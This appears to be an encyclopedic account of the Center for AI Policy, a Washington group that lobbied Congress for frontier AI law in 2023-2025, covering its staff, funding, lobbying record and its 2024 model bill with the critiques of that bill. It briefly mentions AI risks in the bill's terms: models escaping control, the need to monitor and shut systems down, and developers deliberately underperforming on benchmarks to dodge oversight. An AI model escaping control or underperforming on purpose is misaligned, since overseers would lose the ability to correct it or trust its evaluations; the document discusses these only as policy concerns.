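# The Center for AI Policy: a Washington lobby for frontier AI legislation, 2023–2025

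## How CAIP began, who worked there and who paid for it

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small nonprofit that lobbied the United States Congress from June 2023 to May 2025 for binding safety law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its staff thought such systems could cause a catastrophe and made a point of telling Congress so. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's last executive director, wrote that they worried most about bioweapons, "intelligence explosions" in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a gradual loss of human power over society. He wrote that most AI models add little to those dangers, so CAIP asked for laws that would cover only the most advanced systems and chips.

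CAIP's main tool was model legislation, meaning complete draft bills written for legislators to adopt or borrow from. It published two, in April 2024 and April 2025, and both would have required developers of frontier AI to hold government permits.

CAIP was also a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby without the limits placed on charities. Its staff could therefore call for specific laws and endorse candidates for office, but its donors could not deduct their contributions from their taxes.

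The founders believed they had an opening. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, for the news site Semafor, that AI had become one of the hottest topics on Capitol Hill after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In spring 2023, people including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly warned about the technology. According to Green-Lowe, Congress panicked, and people concerned with AI safety wasted the moment because they had no concrete policy to offer and no political network to push it.

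### The launch

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had any political experience. Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, was chief executive. He introduced the group publicly on 28 August 2023. The team also included Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus, who had a computer science background, as chief operating officer (Larsen, 2023, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*).

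Larsen said he wanted to build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. A new federal authority would track the hardware used for AI, license advanced systems and hold developers strictly liable for extreme harms, even without proof of carelessness. It would also have emergency powers to shut down frontier development. Larsen and his colleagues thought that to avert a catastrophe, governments would probably have to block unsafe AI development for several years, and that they would first need to secure computing resources, understand the risks and prepare to close projects.

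Two choices set CAIP apart from most AI governance groups at the time. It would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, while many of the others were developing ideas and building influence to use later. It would also tell policymakers outright that it was making its proposals because of the risk of human extinction.

Within weeks, the Center for AI Policy softened its announcement. The revised version, which gave an application deadline of 30 October 2023, dropped the phrase "stop button" and no longer mentioned extinction. Staff now said they discussed "a diverse range of AI risks" with policymakers while being upfront about their focus on catastrophic ones. The proposals for hardware monitoring, licensing and strict liability had not changed. The revised version also added a fourth named member, Olivia Jimenez, as chief of staff. The team had first advertised for a policy analyst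 but was now looking for a government affairs director, and said it needed more experience of advocacy and of Washington.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, criticized the plan. Much of the criticism concerned CAIP's definition of frontier AI. One draft criterion was a score of 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Larsen said he had set this threshold just above the 68.9 percent scored by Llama 2, then the best model that anyone could download and modify. Another criterion was training on more than a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Critics pointed out that nearly all the Llama models already met this criterion, and that hobbyists and academics had built thousands of variants of them. They therefore disputed CAIP's assurance that its proposals would not impede "the vast majority of AI developers."

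In response, Larsen removed the data criterion, promised to exempt existing open-source models and narrowed the assurance to people who were outside a few large labs and not working with those labs' models. One critic replied that many thousands of people were working with those models. The exchange showed that the team was willing to correct itself in public, but also that it had announced a legal threshold before working out whom it would cover.

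One commenter who shared CAIP's goals raised a different worry, the "unilateralist's curse". When many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic will take it even if the others judge it harmful. Larsen replied that he had consulted many people in AI governance before launching, partly for this reason. He accepted that the project might do damage through political blunders or by making AI a partisan issue, and said some senior people he had spoken to were "bearish" on it.

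### Why Congress

Green-Lowe argued for working through Congress because it can override companies worth many billions of dollars and very rarely repeals its own laws, so a law passed now would still be in force when dangerous AI systems arrive. Presidential orders are less durable: President Biden signed one on AI on 30 October 2023, and his successor canceled it.

On this argument, voluntary standards fail because companies race to release products for fear of falling behind, and it takes only one of them to build something reckless. A company that signs up may also break its word later. Green-Lowe's example was OpenAI, which had promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and, he wrote, broke the promise without financial penalty.

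Green-Lowe rated state law somewhat higher, but thought the federal government could formally overrule it or pressure state politicians into giving way. He cited SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 after members of the state's congressional delegation pressed him to. States also have few resources compared with the companies they would regulate. Green-Lowe noted that Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, more than the $20 million he gave for the entire civil division of California's Department of Justice. In a funding application, *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, CAIP's staff called federal regulation "the only reliable way" to limit what American developers train and deploy.

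CAIP still saw some value in state legislation. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, Green-Lowe told Politico that the bill would have spurred Congress to act and could have bought some time. CAIP reposted the remarks under the heading *Politico: Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley Quash AI Safety Effort* (2024).

The main weakness in the case for lobbying Congress is that Congress may not act. A federal statute would outlast an executive order, but Green-Lowe conceded that Congress might do nothing on a subject for years, however skillfully advocates argued. He therefore changed what counted as success. In 2023 Larsen had wanted to pass meaningful legislation while attention was high. By 2025 Green-Lowe described the task as making the proposals familiar and respectable, so that a worked-out plan would be ready if a disaster or a mass movement pushed Congress to act.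 That is a reasonable aim, but it is much harder for a donor to check whether it has been met.

### From volunteers to a professional staff

CAIP made its first few professional hires in the winter of 2023. Much of the original volunteer team soon left for other projects, leaving the group short-staffed again. For most of its first year it had five or fewer full-time employees. Green-Lowe, whom CAIP had hired to write legislation, kept doing so while managing the team, recruiting new people and writing every grant application, until a director of development arrived in October 2024. The staff reached its full size of ten in January 2025, four months before CAIP closed. Green-Lowe put the average over CAIP's life at about six full-time positions.

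Hiring was awkward because, as Green-Lowe explained, the people with a record of caring about AI safety were mostly philosophers and computer scientists, who seldom know how to work on Capitol Hill. CAIP recruited both AI safety people and people with Capitol Hill experience, and tried to teach each group what the other knew.

CAIP's staff included Brian Waldrip, a former legislative director for the Florida Republican John Mica who had also worked on self-driving vehicles for the House transportation committee. Kate Forscey had advised the California Democrat Anna Eshoo, whose district was in Silicon Valley, on technology policy. Mark Reddish had handled government affairs for APCO International, a trade association for emergency dispatchers and first responders. Green-Lowe credited all three with at least a decade on Capitol Hill, but this seems overstated for Reddish, because the jobs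 Green-Lowe listed for him were at the association and in federal agencies. Marc Ross, the communications director, had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign and worked on Microsoft's defense against antitrust charges.

The AI safety side was younger and more technical. Joe Kwon had spent four years doing research at MIT and Berkeley, partly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and he helped decide which systems CAIP's bills should cover. Tristan Williams had worked at the Center for AI Safety, a separate organization with a similar name. Kraus stayed on from the founding team and ran the newsletter and podcast. Claudia Wilson, who came from neither camp, had worked at Boston Consulting Group and the OECD, and she estimated how much it would cost companies to comply with the proposals.

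Green-Lowe was a lawyer. After graduating from Harvard Law School in 2010, he worked at small firms that represented people who had been injured, fired or evicted, and he litigated product safety cases. Later he advised homeless shelters on the federal rules attached to their funding. He said the first job had taught him how many loopholes can keep a law from working as intended, the second had taught him why red tape does harm, and he had tried to apply both lessons when drafting legislation. He had some experience in data science and had coded neural networks, and according to the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* profile, he taught a course on AI governance. He had never formally led an organization. He had been an effective altruist for 15 years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and preventing AI catastrophe is one of its leading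 causes.

### Money and lobbying

CAIP's first funds came from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, a grant program backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Larsen gave no amounts in the launch announcement, but he did say that CAIP was short of money. According to the revised announcement, about $150,000 would pay for one more full-time employee.

Money soon stopped being a constraint for CAIP, which spent less than half of what it raised in the 2024 filing year. Impala, a service that compiles nonprofits' tax data, lists revenue of $673,200 and expenses of $301,500 for that year. The surplus of $371,700 equals CAIP's net assets, so the group must have started the year with nothing. Since its fiscal year begins on 1 June, these figures almost certainly cover its first twelve months, June 2023 to May 2024.

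Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. He needed about 80 hours to find and recruit a new employee, but only about one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary. According to Impala's summary, no single funder supplied half or more of the revenue. The board consisted of Larsen, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. Both organizations study the dangers of advanced AI.

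CAIP registered to lobby in late 2023. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* quotes its stated purpose from congressional records, which was to support legislation that "mitigates catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". The one bill it named, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, was narrower. It was a proposal from Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, to make companies label AI-generated content. ProPublica lists Kraus, who had never held a government post, as the lobbyist. By 2025 the registered lobbyists were Waldrip, Forscey and Green-Lowe.

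Legis1, which summarizes the spending reports that lobbyists must file each quarter, puts CAIP's lobbying spending since 2024 at $531,720. CAIP reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 for the second. Legis1 has also published a lower total of $483,720, counted from late 2023. The higher figure is more reliable, because the summary with the lower total attributes $531,720 in filings to Forscey alone, and one lobbyist's filings cannot exceed the whole organization's. Meta spent about 45 times the higher figure on lobbying in 2024 alone.

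### The Politico article

CAIP's registration brought it unwelcome attention. In February 2024 Politico published Borderlon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, an article on CAIP and the Center for AI Safety, which had registered its first lobbyist at about the same time. Borderlon reported that each group had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. For CAIP that was roughly a third of its first year's expenses. Until then, organizations worried about AI's threat to humanity had mostly worked out of public view, by funding congressional fellowships and think tanks. Direct lobbying was an escalation, and Borderlon reported that critics saw it as "a well-funded smokescreen to head off regulation and competition".

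The critics said that talk of apocalypse drew attention away from immediate harms, such as lost jobs and discrimination. They also said it served the large AI companies, because heavy rules would keep smaller rivals out. The funding made this sound plausible. Borderlon named Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who finances the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as billionaires whose organizations had close ties to the AI industry. However, the two lobbying groups did not have identical backers. Matsakis had reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, while Larsen's announcement for CAIP mentioned only Lightspeed and private donors.

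The smokescreen theory's charge of heading off regulation is hard to reconcile with CAIP's calls for permits, liability and a government power to halt projects. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and CAIP's proposals would have bound Anthropic too. The complaint about competition is stronger, because a permit costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one, and the LessWrong critics had found in August 2023 that CAIP's draft definition would cover a great deal of small-scale work. CAIP responded that it wanted narrow rules for the most advanced systems, which answers the complaint only if the thresholds are narrow.

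CAIP gave only a brief public account of its funding, writing in its *2024 Democratic National Convention* statement that donors who shared its mission paid for all of its work. A sympathetic blogger, technoskeptic, complained in *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* that Politico had focused on the weaker side of a fight in which industry outspent the skeptics by at least 200 to one. That ratio is a fair guide to which side could buy more influence, but it doesn't show what anyone's motives were.

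Green-Lowe chose to court reporters, and CAIP's staff gave them facts and introductions even when this didn't lead to a quotation. By May 2025 he believed that this had worked and that the press now discussed CAIP's proposals instead of treating it as a "naive or corrupt pet project" of billionaires. The change was less complete than he thought. In October 2024 Politico quoted his argument about the California veto at some length but still introduced CAIP as a nonprofit "with ties to the effective altruism movement".

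## The 2024 model bill: permits, liability and emergency powers

CAIP had answered its critics by promising narrow rules for the most advanced systems. On 9 April 2024 it released the full text of a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, so people could now check that promise. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), Green-Lowe repeated his usual argument for federal law, that companies would not deal with the risk on their own, and added that the government had to be ready to step in quickly in an emergency.

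CAIP had presented the bill a month earlier in *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), noting that it corresponded to one part of a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI. In *Model Legislation* (2024), the page that accompanied the April release, CAIP offered to help congressional offices adapt the bill.

A day later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *RTFB*, a detailed section-by-section reading of the bill. He raised objections but agreed with most of its core ideas.

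### Which systems the bill covered

CAIP's bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. To keep the AI industry from capturing the agency, the bill would have barred anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years from its senior posts. Senior officials would also have been barred from owning AI stocks and from lobbying for three years after they left. Mowshowitz worried that these rules were too harsh. The agency would have been able to hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base salary in many posts.

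The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers. "Low-concern" initially meant any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, and developers of these systems would have had no duties under the bill. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale.

"Medium-concern" systems started at 10^24 FLOP. CAIP thought they had a small chance of turning out more dangerous than expected, for example by speeding up work on bioweapons or cyberattacks. Their developers would have had to register a training plan in advance and test the model every month.

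The bill defined a "high-concern" system as one that had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or was so close to the frontier that nobody fully understood its dangers. Developers would have needed permits for these systems, although a grandfather clause covered existing ones. A medium-concern model became high-concern if it scored 80 percent on any of a set of benchmark tests.

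CAIP left the agency to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern", within 12 months of passage. Rules for deploying such systems were due within 30 months and had to consider whether developers had mathematical proof that a system was robustly aligned (would reliably act as intended) and whether it was inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought no system powerful enough for this tier could currently meet such conditions, which would make the tier in effect a ban whose scope was still undefined.

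He also thought 10^24 FLOP was too low a starting point. California's later frontier AI law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher. CAIP's bill was narrower than that comparison suggests, because crossing its lower threshold triggered only registration and monthly tests.

The 80 percent trigger was a bigger problem because models keep improving, and a score that only the best can reach one year may be ordinary a few years later. The bill would have required the agency to review the high-concern thresholds every year, but only for adequacy. Mowshowitz wanted it to check whether they were still necessary as well. Without that check, the permit system could have come to cover models well behind the frontier.

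### Four permits and one imagined model

The bill would have required developers of high-concern systems to get a separate permit for each of four activities, and a new one after any substantial change. One permit was for holding a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model.

| Permit | What it covered | Main factors in the score |
|---|---|---|
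| Hardware | One specific collection of hardware | Checks on customers' identities, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with its features declared in advance | Maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how capabilities will develop, plans for surprises, a computing budget, protection against the model escaping |
| Model weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
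| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | Evidence of alignment, traceability, control over later changes, ability to monitor the system and shut it down, catastrophic risks |

Under the bill, a company planning to train a chatbot with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the medium-concern threshold, would first have to register who will do the training, where, for what purpose and with how much computing power. It would also have to give the model's final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz found this strange because nobody can know the scores before training, so the company would presumably submit a forecast.

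For three months the tests show nothing unusual. In the fourth month, the model scores 83 percent on one of the benchmarks, so the company must report the result and stop training. The model is now high-concern, and the company needs a permit to continue training it, along with permits for its hardware and for the weights it already has.

Three randomly selected human judges, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", then score the application with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days to approve it, reject it, impose conditions or ask for revisions, although CAIP's drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency might lack the capacity to meet that deadline. If the judges reject the application, the company can appeal to a permanent board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts.

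If the judges approve the application, the company finishes training and applies again, because a deployment permit covers only the final version. Even if the agency meets every deadline, the company could spend 120 days waiting for the two decisions. It would also start at a disadvantage, because one factor in the score was a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" and the company had failed to predict that its model would cross the line.

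The company also would not know what score it needed, because CAIP listed the factors but left the agency to decide how to weigh them. Judges could also consider an applicant's reputation and resources. Mowshowitz concluded that a company could follow every rule and still not get a permit, and that officials could use this discretion to lock out newcomers or someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk. This gives some support to the complaint that CAIP's proposals would protect large companies, because a new firm has little reputation to score. The bill promised small businesses help with application fees, but that would not address this problem.

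Mowshowitz acknowledged that a determined company can obey the letter of fixed rules and still do something reckless. He accepted that the agency needed some discretion but wanted CAIP to turn more of the factors into firm requirements. That seems feasible for cybersecurity, where experts can specify what good protection looks like. It is much harder for a "theory predicting" what a new model will be able to do.

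He also thought the bill gave extra appeals to the wrong side. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake they can make. Under the bill, the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model, yet the companies got the extra chances. Jules Robins, who read the bill at his request, noted that it partly offset this by giving a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough.

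### Weather forecasts and open models

Neil Chilson, whom Reason identifies as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, attacked the bill in the magazine's article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that the agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe (2024) replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempted weather models.

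Green-Lowe was wrong about this. According to Mowshowitz, weather forecasting was on a list of uses that qualified for a fast track, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Their developers would still have had to apply for a permit, but the form was less than two pages long and there was no fee. Chilson's phrase was misleading too, because a low-concern weather model would not have needed even the form. CAIP did exempt narrow systems in its 2025 redraft.

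The fast track may also have been too generous. Robins warned that a model trained for a narrow task could acquire broad abilities, because the best way to predict supply and demand might be to forecast much of what happens in the world. Mowshowitz wanted eligibility to depend mostly on a system's capabilities, whatever its stated purpose.

The two men also disagreed about open-source AI. Chilson wrote that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking false, on the grounds that these projects would pay no application fees and regulators would have to treat them fairly. But a project could pay no fees, receive fair treatment and still have to track its users.

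Mowshowitz read identity checks and traceability as factors in the score for high-concern systems, so Chilson seems to have overstated the legal duty. But he was close to the truth in practice, because once people can download a model's weights, its developer cannot trace them, control what they change or shut the model down. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safety features. Mowshowitz calculated that such a release would fail five of the eight deployment factors.

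CAIP told the judges to weigh the benefits of open development and forbade automatic decisions. Mowshowitz still could not see how a high-concern model with open weights could pass. He did not object, since he thought such models should be illegal, but he considered the promise of a fair hearing empty.

### Lawsuits, crimes and the chip registry

The bill would have made it much easier to sue AI developers. It would have given them a duty of care, so people could sue them for carelessness. It would also have imposed the strict liability that Larsen had proposed in 2023, which requires no proof of carelessness, with an exception for good-faith errors. Private parties and public authorities could have brought cases, and courts could have awarded punitive damages on top of compensation.

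Liability was also joint and several, so any party that contributed to a harm could be liable for all of it. If a developer and a bankrupt customer had together caused $100 million of damage, the victims could have collected the whole sum from the developer.

CAIP ruled out two likely defenses against liability: that the model was open source, and that nobody could have foreseen it would be misaligned. Ruling out the second is hard to reconcile with the exception for good-faith errors, since a careful company surprised by its own model would seem to have a claim to that exception. Mowshowitz supported strict civil liability in principle but thought that CAIP had set liability about as high as it sanely could and that a compromise would probably be wise.

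The most serious crimes carried 10 to 25 years in prison. They included training a model after the agency had rejected the application, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application and defying an emergency order. Lesser offenses carried six months to a year. Mowshowitz noticed that these included working on a frontier model without asking for a permit, so a company that expected a rejection had a reason not to apply.

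Deliberately scoring badly on a benchmark to avoid scrutiny was also a lesser offense, and he thought it should be a felony. His argument was strong, because the monthly tests decided which medium-concern models needed permits, and the imagined company could have avoided the permit process by making its chatbot score 79 percent.

The agency would also have tracked high-performance AI chips. Chilson wrote that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported one covered chip without the right form would have committed a crime. Green-Lowe's letter did not address this criticism. Mowshowitz liked the idea of tracking but wanted to know which chips counted. Robins warned that developers might learn to train frontier models on many scattered ordinary computers, which a chip registry would miss. Mowshowitz expected that method to remain too inefficient for the most dangerous models for some time.

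Chilson also objected that the agency would be funded by its own fines and fees, which would give it a reason to impose more of them. CAIP had not set the fees. The bill's whistleblower protections were much less controversial, and Mowshowitz thought they were obviously right.

### Emergency powers

The bill would have let the president declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk for up to a year, or longer with Congress's approval. The government could then have suspended permits, seized model weights, limited access to hardware or stopped all frontier AI development. It could also have taken any other lawful action that the agency's head considered necessary against an imminent major risk. Chilson called these powers dictatorial and quoted a provision for guards "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities".

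Mowshowitz also disliked states of emergency, but he asked what the critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat, if not shut it down. He believed presidents could already do this in practice and preferred to have the power written into law. That is a good argument for some emergency power, but not for one that lasts a year or includes a catch-all clause. A more limited version has since reached Congress. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a July 2026 bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

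Chilson and Green-Lowe disagreed about how long the agency's administrator could use emergency powers without the president's approval. Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months "on his own authority". Green-Lowe answered that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. Mowshowitz's account covers only emergencies that the president declares, so it doesn't show which figure is right.

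Both figures could be accurate if the bill capped these orders at six months but required the president's approval after two. Green-Lowe would then be right, because Chilson was complaining about what the administrator could do alone. Green-Lowe knew the bill well, but he had made a mistake about weather models in the same letter, so his word is not enough to settle which figure is right. He disputed only the length of the shutdown, and two months would still be a long time for one official to have the power to halt an industry.

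### Limits on Congress and the courts

When the bill came out, Chilson called it "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had seen in his career, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. He singled out the section on the agency's rulemaking, which he thought was an attempt to avoid any check by Congress or the courts.

He later claimed in Reason that the bill exempted the agency from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress block new federal rules. This was an exaggeration. The agency could have used an existing exception in the Act to put an urgent rule into force without the usual 60-day wait, but Congress could still have struck the rule down afterward.

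Another clause did weaken Congress, because it would have let the agency reissue a rejected rule after changing one number. When Congress rejects a rule, the agency normally may not issue substantially the same rule again, but CAIP's bill would have counted a rule as different if it changed just one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress rejected a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could have reissued it with a $1.2 million fine, declared it urgent and enforced it immediately. Mowshowitz called this "clearly shenanigans" and rightly wanted CAIP to delete the clause.

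If the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, CAIP's bill let a court overturn the change only on "clear and convincing evidence" that overturning it would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Rules that loosened the requirements had no such protection, so Chilson had reason to call the system a one-way ratchet.

Mowshowitz was uneasy about the clause but thought the two exceptions reasonable. The exceptions would have helped challengers less than he suggested, because a company would struggle to prove that there was no major risk and the agency would rarely exceed the broad authority CAIP had given it. The bill required courts to interpret that authority broadly and stated that Congress intended to delegate these decisions. CAIP included that statement because of the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court strikes down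 some far-reaching rules that Congress has not clearly authorized.

### Was the bill constitutional?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint stops people from publishing something until officials approve it. Mowshowitz responded that libertarian critics say this kind of thing about almost every bill, which may be true but does not address the constitutional objection.

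*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) later gave Duffield some support, though it came from people who want to restrain dangerous AI. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where CAIP board member Nate Soares also worked. The paper concluded that limits on releasing open models, or on offering access to models online, would be an administrative prior restraint, but that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. On that view, the deployment permit was more vulnerable than the permit for holding weights. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints but do not forbid all of them, so "abjectly" was too strong.

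Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, said the bill's severability clause, which covers what happens to the rest of the law if a court finds one part unconstitutional, almost literally meant that AI was "too scary to follow the constitution". He had misread the clause, which called for courts to reduce security risks only "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution".

Unusually, CAIP also wanted courts to amend any unconstitutional provision in the bill instead of striking that provision down. Mowshowitz thought this was good law, though he admitted he might be misunderstanding it. American courts generally refuse to rewrite statutes, so this approach might not have worked.

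### A bill without sponsors

No member of Congress had sponsored the bill when CAIP released it. The next day a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), argued that promoting it to the press without supporters made AI safety look bad. It said CAIP seemed to be trying to widen the range of policies that people take seriously, but might narrow it instead. It still called the release "a high-integrity action".

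The commentator Jeremiah Johnson was harsher, calling the bill incompetent and likely to hurt the cause of regulation. To check this, Mowshowitz gave the text to an acquaintance with experience getting things done in politics, without sharing his own opinion. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake when an existing one could do the work. One clause, however, wrongly cited section 11, which dealt with appeals, as the source of the emergency powers, which were in section 16.

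Mowshowitz thought CAIP's bill had made this type of regulation more likely, but it also gave opponents an extreme example to use against SB 1047, a milder California bill with a real chance of becoming law. Chilson's article discussed the two bills together and argued that SB 1047 could have "a similarly authoritarian effect". California's legislature still passed SB 1047 later that year.

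## Lobbying Congress and the redrafted bill of 2025

CAIP lobbied mostly through short meetings with congressional staff. By spring 2025 it had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe had also registered as a lobbyist, but he was running the organization. He said the lobbyists met with most of the staffers responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, for half an hour each time. They explained the catastrophic risks of AI and offered introductions to technical experts, sympathetic companies and worried constituents. Green-Lowe found it "humbling and startling" how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose such risks.

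Staffers often asked what other groups thought of CAIP's proposals, because most offices support only bills that they expect to pass. CAIP therefore kept talking to the open-source movement, AI ethics advocates and copyright holders such as the record industry, even when these groups disagreed with it. Offices also asked which part of the public CAIP represented. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP had no persuasive answer and lost credibility when it had no one assigned to organize supporters.

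CAIP used happy hours and expert panels to meet staffers who did not yet know it. The panels covered subjects that offices already cared about. CAIP's *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership* lists briefings on education, music and cybersecurity. Catastrophic risk was often not the main topic, but Green-Lowe thought that looking closely at any use of AI tended to bring up some of the more threatening uses.

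On 24 February 2025, CAIP brought teams from 14 universities to a House office building to demonstrate AI risks. Green-Lowe said in CAIP's press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, that visitors tested tools that designed new viruses, faked audio recordings and misrepresented drone deployments. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. The press release called the exhibitors "leading AI research groups", but Green-Lowe later described them as university AI safety teams and the day as CAIP's first in-person grassroots event. By May the network had grown to 25 colleges, and he hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall, but CAIP closed before then.

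### Did the lobbying change anything?

By May 2025 CAIP had counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 pieces of mainstream media coverage. It had also published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers. These counts are evidence that a small staff worked hard, but they don't measure whether that work changed what Congress did.

CAIP's 406 meetings were too few to cover every member's office even once. They averaged about 50 a quarter over two years, and even if half took place in the last six months, the rate in that period was only about 100 a quarter. In the claim about quarterly meetings, Green-Lowe must have meant a fairly small circle of staffers, probably those in key offices and on key committees.

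He acknowledged that even unwelcome groups can get a meeting or two, because offices would rather humor than offend them. He put more weight on CAIP's repeated meetings with senior staff, such as legislative directors and committee counsels, who he said also came to it for advice. That would be a good sign, but only the offices could confirm his account.

His strongest claim of direct influence, and the hardest to check, is that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. The edits would, for example, strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. He would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts.

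None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed a historically unproductive Congress, but that is only part of the explanation. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's last regular newsletter, Kraus listed several AI-related laws that the same Congress passed, including two annual defense acts and a law that threatened TikTok with a ban.

The endorsements are much easier to verify. Green-Lowe said CAIP had publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Center for AI Policy's *Bill Endorsements* lists eight, including seven whose sponsors had published CAIP's support, and Kraus's newsletter adds two more. The total reaches twelve only if it includes two bills that CAIP said it was "pleased" to see a House committee approve. The Office of Sen. Coons (2025) independently confirmed one endorsement by naming CAIP as one of six organizations supporting the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

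Green-Lowe was proudest of endorsing a bill on synthetic DNA, the Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act. He feared that terrorists would use AI to design a bioweapon and then order the genetic material by mail. The bill would have funded work on standards for screening such orders. He gave the cost as $5 million, but BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists $5 million a year for five years. The standards would have been voluntary, as CAIP acknowledged in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024). The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved the bill in September 2024, but it went no further in that Congress.

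He wrote that CAIP was the only organization listed as an endorser, and called it "pretty insane" that nobody else had stepped up. Other groups did care about the problem, even if he was right about the list. CAIP was one of thirteen organizations and companies that supported a congressional letter on DNA screening, according to the Office of Rep. Brownley's *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*. The others included the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

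The House passed a later bill on DNA screening in July 2026, after CAIP had closed, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. In November the White House issued a national screening policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes. Many other organizations were also working on DNA screening, so CAIP's early endorsement is not evidence that CAIP caused either step.

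CAIP also endorsed two congressional candidates in October 2024 after surveying candidates in notable races, including Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, among its endorsements. Kean later asked the chief executives of AI companies in a letter whether they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's survey.

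Outsiders can check the endorsement and the letter to executives, but these don't show that one led to the other. Kean was already working on AI before CAIP endorsed him. *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup* names him as a sponsor of an AI education bill that the House science committee considered that September. Similar wording could show that Kean's staff borrowed from the survey, but Green-Lowe quoted neither text.

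Green-Lowe's last example was still in progress when he wrote. Several offices had invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the 2026 defense and spending bills, and CAIP had submitted fifteen. He chose these bills because they are essentially the only ones Congress has to pass every year. He did not report that any office had adopted a proposal, so the submissions are not yet evidence of influence.

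Green-Lowe complained that Congress had spent much of two years producing two nonbinding reports on AI, in which the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes dismissing existential risk as unsupported by rigorous evidence. CAIP had not persuaded the people who decided what the reports said, though it may have persuaded individual staffers.

### Smaller proposals

CAIP did not expect Congress to adopt its whole model bill at once, so each year it also offered an "action plan" of three modest proposals. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) came out in July, when an election was about to shorten the legislative calendar. It called for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and better protection for whistleblowers, which might include paying them for exposing risks.

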